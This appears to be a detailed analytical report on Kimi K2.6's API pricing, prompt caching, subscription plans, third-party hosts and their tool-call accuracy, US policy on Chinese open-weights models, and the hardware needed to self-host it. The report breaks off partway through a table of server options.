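0.16 × cached input + 0.95 × new input + 4.00 × output

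According to Puter's *Kimi API Pricing* (2026), a guide from a company that offers its own access to the Kimi models, a successful web search costs half a cent, and the results count as input on the next request. Customers who can wait get 40% off by submitting jobs in batches, so K2.6 costs $0.57 for new input and $2.40 for output. Customers who deposit more money in their accounts get higher rate limits but pay the same price per token.

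Some websites, including *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing*, wrongly list K2.6's input price as $0.60 and its output price as $2.50. *Kimi K2.6 API Pricing* also gives the context window as 128K, half the real size. The $0.60 matches K2.5's input price, but the $2.50 matches neither model's output price. A buyer who relied on these prices would underestimate the bill by about 37%.

### Why cached input matters so much to a coding agent

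A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so each time a coding agent calls K2.6, it has to resend the whole history, including its instructions, tool descriptions, the files it has read and every test result. Cloudflare notes in its documentation that often only a few lines differ from one request to the next.

To process a prompt, the model computes a set of intermediate numbers for each token, which depend on that token and all the tokens before it. A server can store, or cache, these numbers for a while. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server loads the stored numbers and computes only the rest. This saves a lot of computation, and Moonshot charges 83% less for the reused tokens. According to Kimi's caching guide, caching is automatic as long as the earlier request had more than 256 tokens.

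*TraceLab* (2026) measured how much text Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex repeat during coding sessions. For Claude Code, the median step repeated 126,180 tokens, added 857 new ones and produced 252 tokens of output. A step with those token counts would cost about 2.2 cents on K2.6, including 2.0 cents for the repeated text.

*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also cites a set of 8,058 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which 95.6% of the input came from the cache. In the paper's own experiments with open models, the share was between 94% and 98%.

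### A 50-step session, with and without caching

Suppose an agent using K2.6 takes 50 steps to fix a bug. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. At each step, K2.6 writes 500 tokens, including its reasoning, and a tool returns 1,500 tokens. All 2,000 tokens stay in the history, as they would with the setting Moonshot recommends for coding agents.

The second request is then 22,000 tokens long, the third 24,000 and the fiftieth 118,000. Together the 50 requests contain 3.45 million tokens of input, although only 118,000 of them are new.

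| | Tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | $0.53 | $3.17 |
| New input | 118,000 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | 3,475,000 | $0.75 | $3.38 |

(Rounding accounts for the missing cent in the third column.)

Caching cuts the bill by 78%. Even at the reduced price, repeated text accounts for 72% of the remaining bill, and the 25,000 tokens that K2.6 wrote account for 13%.

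Longer sessions cost disproportionately more, because each extra step repeats a longer history. If the same agent took 100 steps, the session would cost $2.28, about three times as much as the 50-step session. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published agent runs and found a similar pattern. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the tool results explained only 4%. The typical run took between 60 and 134 steps, depending on the agent and the model, so a 50-step session is fairly short.

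Real sessions give a similar result at K2.6's prices. *TokTier* (2026) gives totals for 4,265 of the TraceLab sessions, from 43 developers: 52.56 billion tokens of cached input, 2.34 billion of new input and 187 million of output. On K2.6 these would cost about $11,400, or $2.67 per session, compared with about $52,900 without caching. This is only a rough guide to what those developers would have paid, because a tenth of the steps in Claude Code repeated more than 467,000 tokens. That is far more than K2.6 can accept, so it would have had to work with a shorter history.

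### How to lose the discount

The server can reuse a prompt only up to the first point where it differs from an earlier one. If a program puts the current time at the top of every request, everything after the time costs full price. Kimi's current guide recommends putting instructions, tool descriptions and reference material first, in the same order and wording each time, and anything that changes at the end.

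Long pauses also cost money, because servers eventually delete the stored numbers. In the TraceLab sessions, 96% of a step's input came from the cache when less than a minute had passed since the previous step, but only 17% when the gap was over an hour. Those sessions didn't run on Moonshot's servers, and Moonshot's guide for K2.6 didn't specify how long its cache lasted. If the developer in the example went to lunch before the fiftieth step and the cache expired, the input for that step would cost 11 cents instead of 2.

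Sometimes the software between the agent and the model contributes to cache misses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Flash through a hosting service. Two of the agents got 92–98% of their input from the cache, while Claude Code got 2–11% and cost an average of $1.86 per run. The same tokens would have cost about $0.20 at the cache share of one of the other agents. Claude Code's caching worked well on a newer DeepSeek model, so the agent alone didn't cause the problem. On K2.6, new input costs about six times as much as cached input, so a similar failure would raise the bill less steeply, but it could still more than quadruple it. Anyone who budgets on the cached price can check the cache figures that the API returns with each answer.

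Developers can also lose the discount by trying to save tokens. Yang and colleagues tested a common method in which the agent hides all but its ten latest tool results. It saved 19–25% when cached and new input cost the same. But when cached input cost a tenth as much as new input, the method raised costs by 116% for one model and 87% for another. This happened because the server had to reprocess everything that came after each change to the history.

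K2.6's discount on cached input is slightly smaller than the 90% discount Yang and colleagues used in their calculation, so deleting old text pays off considerably sooner. Suppose an agent deletes a 1,000-token result that has 5,000 tokens after it. The server has to reprocess those 5,000 tokens at $0.95 per million instead of $0.16, which costs an extra $0.00395. Each later request saves $0.00016, so the deletion pays for itself only if the agent makes at least 25 more requests. Yang and colleagues' figure was 45.

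### Where the $0.70 blended price comes from

Comparing models on three prices at once is awkward, so Artificial Analysis combines them into one. It assumes that out of every ten tokens, seven are cached input, two are new input and one is output. For K2.6:

0.7 × $0.16 + 0.2 × $0.95 + 0.1 × $4.00 = $0.112 + $0.190 + $0.400 = $0.702

The result is about $0.70 per million tokens. Output accounts for 57% of it, despite being only a tenth of the tokens.

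That is far too much output for a coding agent. In the sessions *TokTier* counted, about 0.3% of all tokens were output and about 95% were cached input. At K2.6's prices, that mix costs $0.21 per million tokens, as does the mix in the 50-step example. The blended price is more than three times that, which is too high for this kind of work.

For other uses it can be too low. Puter's guide gives the example of a customer support chatbot that handles 100,000 messages a month, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Without caching, K2.6 would cost $215 a month, or about $1.65 per million tokens, with output making up more than half the bill. Artificial Analysis also uses a simpler mix, with three parts input to one part output and no caching, to sort closed models into price classes. K2.6 would cost $1.71 per million tokens by that formula. The averages of $0.21, $0.70 and $1.71 are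 all correct for the same list of prices, so buyers need to know their own mix before relying on any of them.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the original Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 for the same programming tasks. If the same were true of K2.6, the extra tokens would add about 30 cents to each task at the typical coding mix.

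### How much dearer was K2.6 than K2.5?

K2.5 cost $0.60 per million tokens of new input, $0.10 of cached input and $3.00 of output, according to Kimi's price page. With K2.6, Moonshot raised the price of new input by 58%, cached input by 60% and output by 33%. Artificial Analysis puts K2.5's blended price at $0.49 on the 7:2:1 mix, so the blended price rose by 43%.

The increase was larger for coding agents, because most of the cost of running them comes from cached input, and its price rose the most. The 50-step session would have cost $0.48 on K2.5 and $0.75 on K2.6, a rise of 56%.

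Moonshot doesn't appear to have given a reason for the price increase. Its price pages just list the new figures. K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, so processing a token should take about the same amount of computing. Higher running costs are therefore probably not the explanation, unless Moonshot was paying more for its hardware. It may have judged that customers would pay more for a better model. It may also have wanted to limit demand. Moonshot was short of computing capacity by July, but there's no evidence that this was already a concern in April.

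### The subscriptions

Moonshot named its plans after musical tempos. Adagio was free, and the four paid plans, Moderato, Allegretto, Allegro and Vivace, all included Kimi Code. Moderato cost $19, which people often rounded to $20. Kimi's *Pricing details* shows a discount of about 20% for subscribers who paid for a year up front.

| Plan at launch (current name) | Price per month | Per month, paid yearly | Agent tasks per month, April | Swarm subtasks at once, April | Swarm subtasks at once, July and now |
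|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adagio (Free) | $0 | $0 | about 6 | none | none |
| Moderato (Plus) | $19 | $15 | about 60 | none | 2 |
| Allegretto (Pro) | $39 | $31 | about 150 | 4 | 4 |
| Allegro (Max) | $99 | $79 | about 360 | 4 | 8 |
| Vivace (Ultra) | $199 | $159 | about 720 | 8 | 8 |

The task counts are estimates from the plan table that Kimi published in launch week. Each plan came with a monthly pool of credits, and everything a subscriber did drew on it according to the tokens used. A Moderato subscriber who used the credits for nothing else could run about 60 typical agent tasks. At the estimated counts, a task cost 32 cents on Moderato and 26 to 28 cents on the more expensive plans, so there was little discount for buying more.

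Kimi Code had two further limits. The first was on requests in any five-hour period, which Kimi put at roughly 300 to 1,200 in April, depending on the plan. An agent that takes 50 steps makes about 50 requests, so 300 requests would cover six sessions like the one in the example. If each tool call took one request, Moonshot's showpiece 13-hour run needed about 385 requests every five hours, which is more than the lowest limit.

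The second limit was weekly. Kimi Code credits refreshed every seven days from the date of subscription, and unused credits did not carry over. Someone who programmed heavily for one week and not at all for the next three would lose three-quarters of the four weeks' allowance.

These limits surprised some paying customers. In March, before K2.6, a subscriber posted *On $99 plan but ran out of quota in 3 days* on Moonshot's forum. The reply explained the two limits and called the subscriber a power user, since the plan should last most individuals much longer. Another reply, in the thread *Error code*, explained that Kimi Code had switched from counting requests to counting tokens. The change favors people whose sessions make good use of the cache, but makes it harder to predict when the allowance will run out.

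The swarm limits are much lower than Moonshot's advertising suggests. Cloudflare (2026) repeated the advertised figures of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps in its launch notice. In April, even the $199 plan apparently allowed only eight subtasks at once, and Moderato didn't include swarms. By July, Moonshot had raised Allegro's limit to eight and given Moderato two (Kimi, 2026).

The two sets of figures can both be true if 300 is the total number of sub-agents a job uses. Such a job would need at least 38 rounds of eight on the top plan and 150 rounds of two on the cheapest. But a subscriber could not have 300 agents working at once. Anyone who needs that would have to build a swarm on the API, within its rate limits.

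### Who should have subscribed?

A coding agent would have to use about 90 million tokens before Moderato, at $19, became a better deal than the API, because the agent's tokens cost only about $0.21 per million on average. At the blended price of $0.70 per million, the break-even point would be about 27 million tokens.

At 75 cents each, $19 pays for 25 sessions of 50 steps, or slightly more than one per working day. With yearly billing, the break-even point is 20 sessions a month. Longer sessions lower the break-even point. At $2.67 each, the average for the sessions that *TokTier* counted, $19 pays for only seven.

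The API was probably the better deal for people who used Kimi Code a few times a month, and a subscription for those who used it most days. We can't be sure because Moonshot doesn't publish how many tokens each plan includes, and shows subscribers only the percentage they have left. If the $19 plan ran out after ten sessions, for example, it would have been a bad deal no matter how often someone used it.

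Some indirect evidence suggests that the plans were generous. Subscribers who run out of credits can now buy more, which Moonshot calls Extra Usage. Kimi's *Membership Benefits* describes the price of Extra Usage as close to the API's and advises heavy users to upgrade their subscription instead, because that is usually cheaper. This implies that a token costs less through a subscription than through the API, at least for people who use up their credits. Moonshot has an interest in selling bigger plans, but it would also make sense for it to sell credits cheaply, since many subscribers won't use all of theirs.

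Moonshot offered Kimi Code for personal development. In June it listed its own command-line program, Claude Code and Roo Code as the supported tools, and warned that using a Kimi Code key with other tools could count as misuse and lead to restricted access. A company that wanted to put K2.6 in its own product had to use the API.

### What Moonshot charges now

Kimi's *Membership plans overview* lists the paid plans as Plus, Pro, Max and Ultra, at the same prices as before. New subscribers no longer have a weekly limit on Kimi Code, although the K2.7 Code price page from Kimi (2026) still describes weekly quotas. The five-hour limit and the monthly credit pool remain. People on the old plans can keep them, including the weekly limit, or switch to the new ones.

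Removing the weekly limit helps people who work in bursts. It's harder to tell whether the credits have changed, because Moonshot has replaced the estimated task counts with multiples. Pro has twice the agent credits, Max five times and Ultra ten times, presumably compared with Plus. In April, the more expensive plans offered 2.5, 6 and 12 times as many tasks as Moderato. Either Plus now includes more than Moderato did, or the bigger plans have become worse value.

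Kimi Claw, an always-on cloud agent, uses about 0.6% of a member's shared credit pool every day even when idle, according to the current version of Kimi's *Pricing details*. That comes to about 18% over a month.

Plus also includes K3, which costs much more than K2.6 through the API:

| Model | Cached input | New input | Output | Blended price (7:2:1) | 50-step session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
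| K2.5 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0.49 | $0.48 |
| K2.6 | $0.16 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.70 | $0.75 |
| K2.7 Code | $0.19 | $0.95 | $4.00 | $0.72 | $0.85 |
| K3 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2.31 | $1.73 |
| K3.1 Pro | $0.20 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $1.54 | $1.15 |

K2.7 Code's cached input costs 19% more than K2.6's, although the two models appear to cost the same. K2.7 Code writes fewer reasoning tokens, but the savings don't quite cover the difference. Even if all 500 tokens written at each step were reasoning, and K2.7 Code wrote 30% fewer of them, as Moonshot reported, the 50-step session would cost $0.77, two cents more than on K2.6. K2.7 Code would have to finish the job in fewer steps to be cheaper. Moonshot also sells a faster version at twice the price.

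On the K3 price page (Kimi, 2026), new input costs more than three times as much as K2.6's, and output nearly four times as much. The gap is narrower for coding agents, because K3's cached input costs less than twice as much as K2.6's. Moonshot now charges separately for writing K3 input to the cache. With the standard five-minute storage, a write costs the same as new input, so the total doesn't change. One-hour storage doubles the write price to $6.00 per million tokens, which pays off if the customer reuses the text at least twice within the hour.

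K3.1 Pro replaced K3 as Moonshot's flagship on 23 October, according to Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), a guide from a billing software company. Its price per token is a third lower than K3's, but Puter found that it wrote 2.1 times as many output tokens on the same prompts and cost about 40% more per answer. The session costs in the table assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, so a K3.1 Pro session may well cost more than $1.15.

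The price page that Kimi (2026) updated on 26 October still listed K2.6 at its launch prices, but Moonshot is phasing out the K2 models. It discontinued K2.5 on 31 August. Kimi's *Model Pricing* states that accounts registered before 31 October can still use the K2 models, but that Moonshot plans to retire all of them, including K2.7 Code, by the end of December 2026. After that, customers who want to keep using K2.6 will need to run the weights themselves or find another host.

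## Who served K2.6 on launch day, and was it the same model everywhere?

At least five outside companies sold access to K2.6 on 20 April, the day Moonshot released it. Artificial Analysis named Novita, Baseten, Fireworks and Parasail that day, and Cloudflare announced its own service. All five started from the same weights, which can still give noticeably different results on different hosts. Moonshot knew this from earlier Kimi models and published a set of tests alongside K2.6 to catch the differences.

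### What day-zero support takes

Offering a model on its release day is called day-zero support. To provide it, a host needs the weights early, software that can run them, and enough free GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing.

To serve K2.6 on launch day, a host that first got it at the public release would have had a few hours to download roughly 594 gigabytes, load the model and test it. Moonshot AI said in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it lets hosts test models before release so that they find faults before their customers do. Moonshot didn't name the hosts that got K2.6 early, but Cloudflare was very probably one, since it described its launch as "in partnership with Moonshot AI for Day 0 support".

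The software has to carry out exactly the calculations that the model's architecture requires, and engineers may need weeks to add support for a new architecture. They could skip that work for K2.6 by reusing their K2.5 setup. The two models also take up about the same amount of memory, so a host could move GPUs from K2.5 to K2.6 as its customers switched, which is easier than finding more GPUs.

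### How Cloudflare got ready

Cloudflare offered K2.6 on launch day through Workers AI, a service that lets developers call AI models on Cloudflare's machines and pay by the token. It had added K2.5 on 19 March 2026, 51 days after Moonshot released that model. Until then, Workers AI had mostly offered small models, and Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.5 now available on Workers AI* describes K2.5 as the platform's first "frontier-scale" open model.

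Cloudflare did much of the necessary work in those 51 days. Chen, Flansburg and colleagues wrote in *Powering the agents* that Cloudflare had been developing custom kernels for K2.5 that work with Infire, its own serving software. Kernels are small programs that make the model's calculations run efficiently on a GPU. Hosts also have to decide how to divide a model this large among machines. They can put different experts on different GPUs, or have one group of machines process prompts while another generates the answers. This work depends much more on the architecture than on the particular weights, so most of it should have carried over to K2.6.

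Cloudflare offered K2.6 with its full context window, about 262,100 tokens. Developers moving from K2.5 had to change two names in their code. The setting that controls reasoning changed from `enable_thinking` to `thinking`, and the field containing the reasoning changed from `reasoning_content` to `reasoning`. Code that still read the old field would get nothing, and developers who kept the old setting might keep paying for reasoning they had meant to turn off.

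Cloudflare's *Pricing*, last updated on 24 August, lists K2.6 at Moonshot's prices, from $0.16 per million tokens of cached input to $4.00 for output. It also matches Moonshot's prices for K2.5 and K2.7 Code. Cloudflare's selling point was that developers could run the model on the same platform as the rest of their agent.

To get the cached price reliably on Cloudflare, customers had to label each session. The cached data is held on the machine that processed the last request, and the next request may go to a different one. The label helps Cloudflare send all of a session's requests to the same machine.

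Cloudflare also warned that it couldn't guarantee to process every request, because customers who pay by the token share the same GPUs. Requests that can wait may go into a queue, and in Cloudflare's internal tests these usually ran within five minutes.

### Did Kimi really cut Cloudflare's costs by 77%?

Cloudflare says an agent that checks the company's code for security problems processes more than 7 billion tokens a day. Chen and colleagues estimated that the agent would have cost $2.4 million a year on a "mid-tier proprietary model", and that running it with Kimi on Workers AI cut the cost by 77%.

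The arithmetic is plausible. Seven billion tokens a day is about 2.6 trillion a year, so the two bills come to roughly $0.94 and $0.22 per million tokens. The $0.22 figure is between K2.5's prices for cached and new input, as one would expect from an agent that rereads a lot of code.

But the claim is about K2.5, not K2.6. It also comes from the company selling the service, which called its calculation "rough math" and didn't name the other model. Cloudflare reported that the agent found more than 15 confirmed problems in one codebase, but not how many false alarms it raised or how many problems the more expensive model would have found.

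The saving on K2.6 would have been smaller. If Cloudflare valued its own use at list prices, the same tokens would have cost 33% to 60% more on K2.6 than on K2.5, or about $740,000 to $880,000 a year. That is still a saving of 63% to 69%. K2.6 also used significantly more tokens than K2.5 in Artificial Analysis's tests, which would have reduced the saving further.

### Other hosts and their prices

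DeepInfra's *Kimi K2.6 API Benchmarks* (2026) lists nine companies selling K2.6 ten days after the launch, including Moonshot. Clarifai, SiliconFlow, Together and DeepInfra itself had joined the launch-day hosts, although Baseten wasn't on the list. NVIDIA had added the model to its catalog the day before.

The last column shows how long each host would take to write the 25,000 output tokens in the earlier example of a 50-step coding session.

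| Seller, 30 April 2026 | New input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Output speed, tokens per second | Time to write 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasail | $0.60 | $2.80 | 21 | 20 minutes |
| DeepInfra | $0.75 | $3.50 | 16 | 26 minutes |
| Fireworks | $0.95 | $4.00 | 69 | 6 minutes |
| Moonshot | $0.95 | $4.00 | not given | not given |
| Cloudflare | same average price as Moonshot | same average price as Moonshot | 67 | 6 minutes |
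| Clarifai | same average price as Moonshot | same average price as Moonshot | 157 | under 3 minutes |

Parasail charged 37% less than Moonshot for new input and 30% less for output. Hosts can undercut Moonshot because they didn't pay to train K2.6 and its license doesn't require them to share revenue. The hosts also sell nearly the same product, so a lower price is one of the few ways to stand out.

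DeepInfra recommended itself, even though it was the slowest of the five hosts with published speeds and the second cheapest. Its main argument was its cached price of $0.15 per million tokens, which is a good argument for coding agents. But it wrongly claimed to be the only seller on the list with a cached price, when Moonshot had one too. The 50-step session would have cost $0.68 on DeepInfra and $0.75 on Moonshot's API. Parasail didn't publish a cached price. If it charged the full rate for repeated text, the session would have cost $2.14 there, nearly three times as much as on Moonshot's API, despite Parasail's lower list prices.

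Prices fell further over the summer. An Artificial Analysis comparison from 26 October lists what appear to be blended prices per million tokens. DeepInfra charges $0.51, Fireworks $0.52, Nebius $0.53, CoreWeave $0.60, Novita $0.67 and Moonshot $0.71. Microsoft Azure is by far the most expensive at $1.91.

By then, a cheaper host could also be faster. In the same comparison, Nebius, which charged about a quarter less than Moonshot, took 20 seconds to reason through a question and write a 500-token answer. Moonshot took 62 seconds and DeepInfra took 81.

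More providers probably sold K2.6 than these comparisons include. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, an undated, anonymous table, lists 22 sellers. Its price for Cloudflare doesn't match Cloudflare's own, so the individual figures need checking.

### Why the same weights can behave differently

Besides the weights, a host needs software that converts a conversation into the exact text format the model was trained on, picks each next token using the probabilities the model outputs, and parses the result. An error in any of these steps can make the model seem worse than it is.

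Tool calls break especially easily. To search the web or run a program, K2.6 writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The host's software has to recognize this text and pass it on. If a bracket is missing or the tool's name has an unexpected form, the call may not reach the agent.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a detailed example from September 2025's update of K2. An engineer sent 4,000 test requests to the model running on vLLM, one of the free programs Moonshot recommends. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on the same requests. vLLM managed 218.

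The model wasn't at fault in most of these cases. The engineer traced the failures to three errors in how vLLM and Moonshot's files worked together:

- vLLM left out a marker that tells the model its turn has begun, because a security rule made it discard a setting it didn't recognize. The model often carried on the user's text instead of answering.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM changed its format, and the prompt ended up containing a stray piece of computer code.
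- Moonshot's format for labeling a tool call looks like "functions.search:2". The model sometimes wrote just "search:2", especially after seeing labels like that earlier in the conversation, and vLLM then threw away the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected its files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. But 24% of attempted calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. These faults were unrelated to the architecture, so a host could reuse its K2.5 setup correctly and still get the text format wrong.

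The versions also differed in precision. Moonshot publishes most of K2.6's weights in INT4, but DeepInfra and Together labeled their versions FP4, and SiliconFlow labeled its version FP8. FP4 also uses four bits, but its values are unevenly spaced. If the INT4 values are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, FP4 has no 5 or 7 on the same scale, so converting the weights means rounding them a second time. Moonshot trained the model to cope only with the first rounding. FP8 can represent all sixteen INT4 values, so any loss would come from the parts of the model that Moonshot left at higher precision. There don't seem to be any public measurements of how much either conversion hurts K2.6.

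Settings can matter just as much, and customers can get these wrong themselves. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and Moonshot AI recommends 1.0 in thinking mode and 0.6 in instant mode. The way to turn off reasoning depends on the host. Moonshot's API uses one format, vLLM and SGLang use another, and the host Doubleword used the `enable_thinking` name that Cloudflare had dropped.

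### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot built the first version of its tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, after users of the original K2 complained. That version covered only tool calls. Moonshot later found that many complaints about K2 Thinking came from wrong temperature and similar settings, and made its own API enforce the right ones. It then noticed a large gap between its API's score and an outside host's on a public benchmark. After checking other hosts, it concluded that such gaps were widespread, but didn't publish their size.

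The version released with K2.6 has six parts:

| Test | What the host's model has to do | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Apply the required settings | Wrong temperature or similar parameters |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in about five minutes | A broken image system |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics with very long reasoning | Memory errors and damage from low precision |
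| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools at the right moments and in the right format | Faulty prompts and parsing |
| SWE-Bench | Fix real software problems | Faults that appear only in a full agent session |

A host must pass the first test before it runs the others. It can then compare its scores with those of Moonshot's API, which got 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on the image-based version of MMMU Pro. The long mathematics problems are a clever choice because a small error in every token can ruin reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, even though it may not affect a short answer. Moonshot didn't publish its SWE-Bench test, which needs a special environment for running code. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

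The tool-call test has two scores. Schema accuracy is the share of a host's tool calls that have a valid format. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. It is an F1 score, which combines two percentages, precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

When the repaired vLLM setup called a tool, Moonshot's API had also called one for the same request 82.0% of the time (precision). The setup called a tool on 85.2% of the requests where Moonshot's API had done so (recall), which gives an F1 of 83.6%. Because the model's choices are partly random, Moonshot's API itself averaged only 84% when Moonshot reran it and compared the results with its earlier ones. Moonshot accepted any score above 80% for that model, and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

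The most recent results for outside hosts appear to be from 15 November 2025, five months before K2.6. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* covers K2 Thinking and the September version of K2. These are the schema accuracy scores for some of the companies that later hosted K2.6:

| Host | K2 Thinking | K2, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
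| Novita | 96.5% | 100% |
| Parasail | 87.1% | not tested |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Baseten | not tested | 72.5% |

An agent with a score of 87% would average six or seven failures over 50 tool calls, and only about one such session in a thousand would have none. Agents can often retry a failed call, but each retry uses more tokens.

A host could make valid tool calls without making the right ones. Groq, another host, had perfect schema accuracy for the September version of K2, but its trigger similarity was 69.5%, well below Moonshot's minimum. On K2 Thinking, a host called Chutes made almost twice as many tool calls as Moonshot.

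These scores don't show how the hosts did with K2.6. Several hosts scored very differently on the two models tested on the same day, so a host's score on one Kimi model doesn't reliably predict its score on the next. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard in April, but it doesn't seem to have published any K2.6 results except its own. Customers who wanted to know in April whether the cheap hosts were lowering quality to save money had to run the tests themselves.

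Moonshot also has an interest in the results, since it competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own API as the standard. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* advertises the official API's advantage in tool calls, citing a test by Andon Labs. Still, the differences were real, at least in 2025. vLLM's engineer independently found the same kind of problem and explained its causes, and several of Moonshot's competitors got perfect scores.

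### Where K2.6 is still available

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed ten companies still offering K2.6 in late November 2026, including Moonshot. The nine outside hosts were Baseten, CoreWeave, DeepInfra, Fireworks, GMI, Microsoft Azure, Novita, Parasail and SiliconFlow. The list includes all four launch-day hosts that Artificial Analysis named in April, but not Nebius, which was on the October list. It is incomplete, because it leaves out Cloudflare, which had K2.6 on its price list in August.

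Artificial Analysis now labels K2.6 deprecated and suggests K3 instead. Doubleword retired the model on 30 October and recommended GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, or K3 for customers who wanted to stay with Kimi. More hosts will probably drop K2.6, since keeping a trillion-parameter model loaded makes little sense once most customers have left. Moonshot plans to retire its K2 models by the end of December, which could send some customers to the remaining hosts for a while.

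K2.6's successor for programming, K2.7 Code, has reached a much larger audience through GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, where it is the first open-weights model that users can select. GitHub runs it on Azure, so users' code doesn't go to Moonshot. The model is off by default for business customers, and GitHub advises their administrators to check open-weights models against their security and compliance rules before turning it on.

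### The House report on Chinese models

US policy may force some American customers to stop using K2.6. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. They recommend keeping these models out of government systems and federal contracts, with waivers in only a few cases, and out of the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The recommendations aren't law, but if Congress or federal agencies adopted them, a contractor would need a waiver to use K2.6 for government work, even through an American host.

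The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that models are even harder to track than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product, and they cite Cursor's Composer 2 as an example. They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and warn that some of the cheap models may rise in price.

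The chairmen accept that companies have good reasons to use these models. Their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), listed competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the report also concedes that American developers don't yet offer an open model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. The committees found that a company is much less likely to send user data straight to China if it runs the models on American servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the summer that "open-source models that are excellent should be used," as quoted in CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

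Local hosting doesn't remove every risk. The CNAS article notes that a Chinese model can still repeat the Communist Party's positions, such as its denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, wherever it runs. Independent researchers cited in the House report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always neglect security to save money up front.

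The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a hosted model than for a radio on a tower. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that reaches K2.6 through a host's API can usually switch quickly too, by sending its requests to another model after some testing. A company that has fine-tuned K2.6 and built a product around it is closer to DoorDash's slower case. The chairmen's argument about tracking is stronger. They propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi on the first day.

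## What does it take to run a private copy, and when does it pay?

To run K2.6 privately, a company needs a server with well over 600 gigabytes of fast memory, which usually means four to eight high-end data-center GPUs. Renting such a server saves money only for heavy users. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs as much as Moonshot's API at about 700 million tokens a day without caching. Coding agents get most of their input at the cached price, so their break-even point is about 4.2 billion tokens a day.

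### How much memory the model needs

Kimi K2.6 is a 595 GB download, according to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, a list of supported hardware. Its trillion weights would take 500 GB if all were stored at four bits. About two-thirds of the difference is scaling factors for the four-bit weights, and most of the rest is the parts of the model that Moonshot AI left at 16 bits.

Some hardware calculators give a figure three times as high. ApX, a website with AI courses and a memory calculator, lists 1,863 GB of weights by default and recommends 16 H200 GPUs. That assumes 16 bits per weight, but Moonshot doesn't ship K2.6 that way. A buyer who followed this advice would rent twice as many GPUs as necessary. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing center Discoverer, makes a similar mistake by describing Moonshot's main repository as a 2-terabyte download.

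The server also needs memory for the context, because it stores intermediate numbers for every token in a conversation. K2.6 compresses these to 576 values in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per value:

576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

A full context window of 262,144 tokens therefore takes 18.4 GB. The 118,000-token history at the end of the earlier 50-step session takes 8.3 GB. ApX's calculator gives 13.3 GB for an 8,000-token context, but the right answer is under 0.6 GB. Its figure would match a model without the compression.

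Discoverer estimates that a server with eight H200s has about 450 GB left for context after loading the model. In principle, that is enough for 24 full context windows if the contexts are divided among the GPUs, but only three in the simplest setup, where each GPU keeps a copy of every context. Both vLLM and SGLang have settings for dividing the contexts, and a busy server needs them.

### Which servers work

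Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* uses one server with eight H200 GPUs as its example for both vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's and SGLang's own guides to the model list other options, and NVIDIA has a version that needs only four of its newer GPUs.

| GPUs | Total GPU memory | Weight format | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
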